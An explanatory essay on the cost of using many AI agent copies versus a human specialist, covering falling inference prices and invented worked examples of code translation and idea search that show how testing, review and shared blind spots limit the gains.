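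*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats cheaper copies as a kind of population growth and better copies as a separate input. In its model, if copies multiply without improving, people still have to do essential tasks, which limits progress. Improving the copies without adding more keeps the number of researchers fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth either. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of very rapid progress seriously, accept that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

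Whether more copies help with a single job depends on what runs out first. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a laboratory can run 20 experiments a month, and 1,000 copies each propose one, the last proposal will wait more than four years. The laboratory would do better with a few copies that choose experiments well. But if a computer can check each proposal in a second, even the thousandth copy is worth having.

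### What falling prices change

The number of copies a client can afford is rising quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

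Suppose a client has $1,000 and each attempt costs $4. If prices fall 13-fold each year, the budget covers 250 attempts now, 3,250 after one year and 42,250 after two. For work that either passes or fails, 250 attempts give 90% coverage if the agent succeeds about 0.9% of the time, and 3,250 attempts give the same coverage at about 0.07%. The gain is smaller where quality varies by degree. If quality follows a normal distribution, about one attempt in 250 is at least 2.7 standard deviations better than the agent's average, one in 3,250 is at least 3.4 better and one in 42,250 is at least 4.1 better. A year of falling prices adds less than one standard deviation to the best draft, and the client benefits only if somebody can identify that draft.

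The 13-fold figure is an average over levels of performance that AI systems reached at different times. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This weakens the case for mediocre copies. Suppose an attempt costs $4 with an old, weak model and $200 with the newest one, so that one strong attempt costs as much as 50 weak ones. Because the initial rate slows, the price of the strong model's level of performance might fall about 40-fold in its first year, to $5. The price of the weak model's level, falling at the slower rate, would drop to 85 cents. One strong attempt would then cost only as much as about six weak ones, and waiting a year may be better than building a system around thousands of weak copies.

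Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier analysis, found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running the leading models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so a client who always wants the best model may save nothing.

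Prices for answering benchmark questions also leave out much of what a finished job costs. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price should include retries, checking and a person's final approval, and expected that total to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. The engineer's fee would pay for between five and 100 attempts by GPT-5, but an engineer may still have to choose among them.

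### A job that divides well

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method. A company wants to translate 400 software modules into a new programming language. A specialist who charges $100 an hour would take four hours per module, or 40 working weeks and $160,000 for all 400, and would get 1% of the modules wrong. An agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, each of which takes half an hour and costs $3. The specialist spends one hour per module writing tests that accept every correct translation and 2% of the wrong ones. Copies of the agent try each module until an attempt passes its tests.

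An attempt passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412, so each module needs about 1/0.412 = 2.4 attempts. All 400 modules need about 971 attempts, which cost $2,900. Of the attempts that pass, 0.012/0.412, or 2.9%, are wrong, so the company receives about 12 faulty modules, compared with four from the specialist. If the specialist takes five hours to find and repair each fault, the repairs cost about $5,800. With $40,000 for the tests, the total is about $49,000, less than a third of the specialist's price.

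The specialist needs ten weeks to write the tests. In that time, a single copy running day and night could make all 971 attempts, which take about 486 hours. With 400 copies, the attempts would take less than a day once the tests were ready, but the project would still take more than ten weeks. One copy can take over about 70% of the specialist's hours on this job, and adding more copies would not replace any of the rest.

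Now suppose the copies tend to fail on the same modules. The success rate still averages 40%, but it is 50% on 320 of the modules and zero on the other 80. If the copies keep trying until something passes, all 80 of those modules eventually get a wrong translation that the tests accept. The company receives about 86 faulty modules instead of 12, and the copies make more than 4,600 attempts. A limit of ten attempts per module helps far more than extra copies could, reducing the faults to about 21 and leaving 65 modules for the specialist to translate by hand.

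Coordination can add a further cost. Suppose the modules exchange data through 600 connections, and the copies make incompatible choices on 5% of them. Repairing the 30 mismatches costs $12,000 at four hours each. If the specialist first spends 40 hours writing shared conventions, and this lowers the rate to 1%, the conventions and the remaining repairs together cost $6,400.

| Change to the original assumptions | Attempts | Faulty modules | Total cost |
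|---|---|---|---|
| None | 971 | 12 | $49,000 |
| Agent succeeds 20% of the time | 1,852 | 30 | $60,000 |
| Tests accept 4% of wrong attempts | 943 | 23 | $54,000 |
| 80 modules out of reach, ten attempts at most | 1,359 | 21 | $81,000 |
| 5% of connections mismatched | 971 | 12 | $61,000 |
| Tests take two hours per module | 971 | 12 | $89,000 |
| Attempts become 13 times cheaper | 971 | 12 | $46,000 |
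| Tests already exist | 971 | 12 | $9,000 |

The cost of the tests matters most, followed by the share of modules that the agent can't translate. A year of falling AI prices saves only $3,000. The company should look for a cheaper way to check the work. It already has a working program, so it might run the old and new versions of each module on the same inputs and compare the results. This could replace many of the specialist's tests. To match the specialist's reliability on delivery, the checks would have to accept no more than about 0.7% of wrong attempts.

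### A job that needs one idea

In a second invented example, a company needs one new idea for a manufacturing process. Each attempt by an agent costs $1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a good idea. An AI reviewer costs 10 cents per proposal and passes every good idea, along with one in 1,000 bad ones. A laboratory test costs $2,000 and is always right.

A 90% chance of having at least one good idea takes about 23,000 attempts. On average, those attempts contain 2.3 good ideas, and the reviewer passes all of them along with 23 bad ones. If the company adopts one of the accepted ideas at random, it has about a 9% chance of success, even though the pool has 90% coverage. Testing all 25 or so accepted ideas raises the chance to 90%, at a total cost of about $76,000.

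More than half of that money goes on testing bad ideas. The company can lower the average cost to about $30,000 by testing each accepted idea as it appears and stopping at the first good one. If 1,000 copies work at once and each attempt takes an hour, they finish in about a day. But if the laboratory can run five tests at a time and each takes a week, testing all the accepted ideas takes five weeks.

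| Change to the original assumptions, with 23,000 attempts | Chance that the pool contains a good idea | Ideas to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 25 | $76,000 |
| Reviewer passes 1 bad idea in 10,000 | 90% | 5 | $35,000 |
| Attempts and reviews become 13 times cheaper | 90% | 25 | $53,000 |
| Each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance | 21% | 23 | $72,000 |
| Even odds that the idea is out of reach, otherwise a 2 in 10,000 chance | 50% | 25 | $76,000 |

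The last row shows the effect of a possible blind spot. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but no number of attempts can raise the overall chance of success above 50%.

Shared mistakes can also mislead the reviewer. Suppose 5% of the copies propose the same bad idea, and the reviewer always accepts it. About 1,150 copies of that idea then pass, and only one in 500 accepted proposals is good. This does no harm if the company groups duplicates before testing, because the whole group needs only one test. But treating the idea's popularity as evidence for it would be ruinous.

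The company could also have each copy read a list of earlier proposals and avoid repeating them. Suppose the extra reading raises the cost of an attempt from $1 to $2. Including the cost of reviewing and testing false alarms, each attempt effectively costs $4.10 instead of $3.10. The company breaks even on the list if it raises a copy's chance of finding a good idea by about a third.

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the most important input and the hardest to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to see about 30,000 failures in a row, which is more attempts than the job was supposed to take. So it has to rely on the indirect evidence described earlier, such as failed attempts that contain parts of the answer. If that evidence is weak, the company should release the budget in stages and compare each stage with what a specialist or a stronger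 model could do for the same money.

### Common errors

The most misleading error is reporting coverage as success. A supplier could truthfully tell the second company that its system has a 90% chance of finding a good idea, even though the company would have only a 9% chance of picking a good one from the accepted pool without further tests.

Estimates also tend to leave out the expert's time. In the translation job, the attempts cost less than 2% of the specialist's fee, but calling the work 50 times cheaper would ignore the 400 hours the specialist would still have spent on tests and the almost 60 on repairs. A fair estimate includes the time of everyone who wrote a specification, chose the milestones, labelled the trial data or approved the result. If the tests will serve for several projects, the client can spread their cost, but should say so.

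The cost of the copies should include their failed attempts, as with the Erdős problems. But it is also a mistake to count the copies' failures while assuming that the expert always succeeds. If the specialist in the second example would have found the idea only half the time, the comparison should include that failure rate.

Some estimates convert tokens into "human-equivalent" workers and treat those workers as interchangeable with staff, even on tasks the copies can't do. Others measure the success rate on the few easiest tasks and apply that success rate to the rest, or assume that doubling the copies halves the time even when the work can't continue until one person writes tests.

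The estimate also depends on whether the expert works alone. Many estimates compare 1,000 copies with an unaided expert, but the expert can use the same agent. In the translation job, a specialist who ran one copy and checked its output would be doing almost exactly what the cheapest plan requires.
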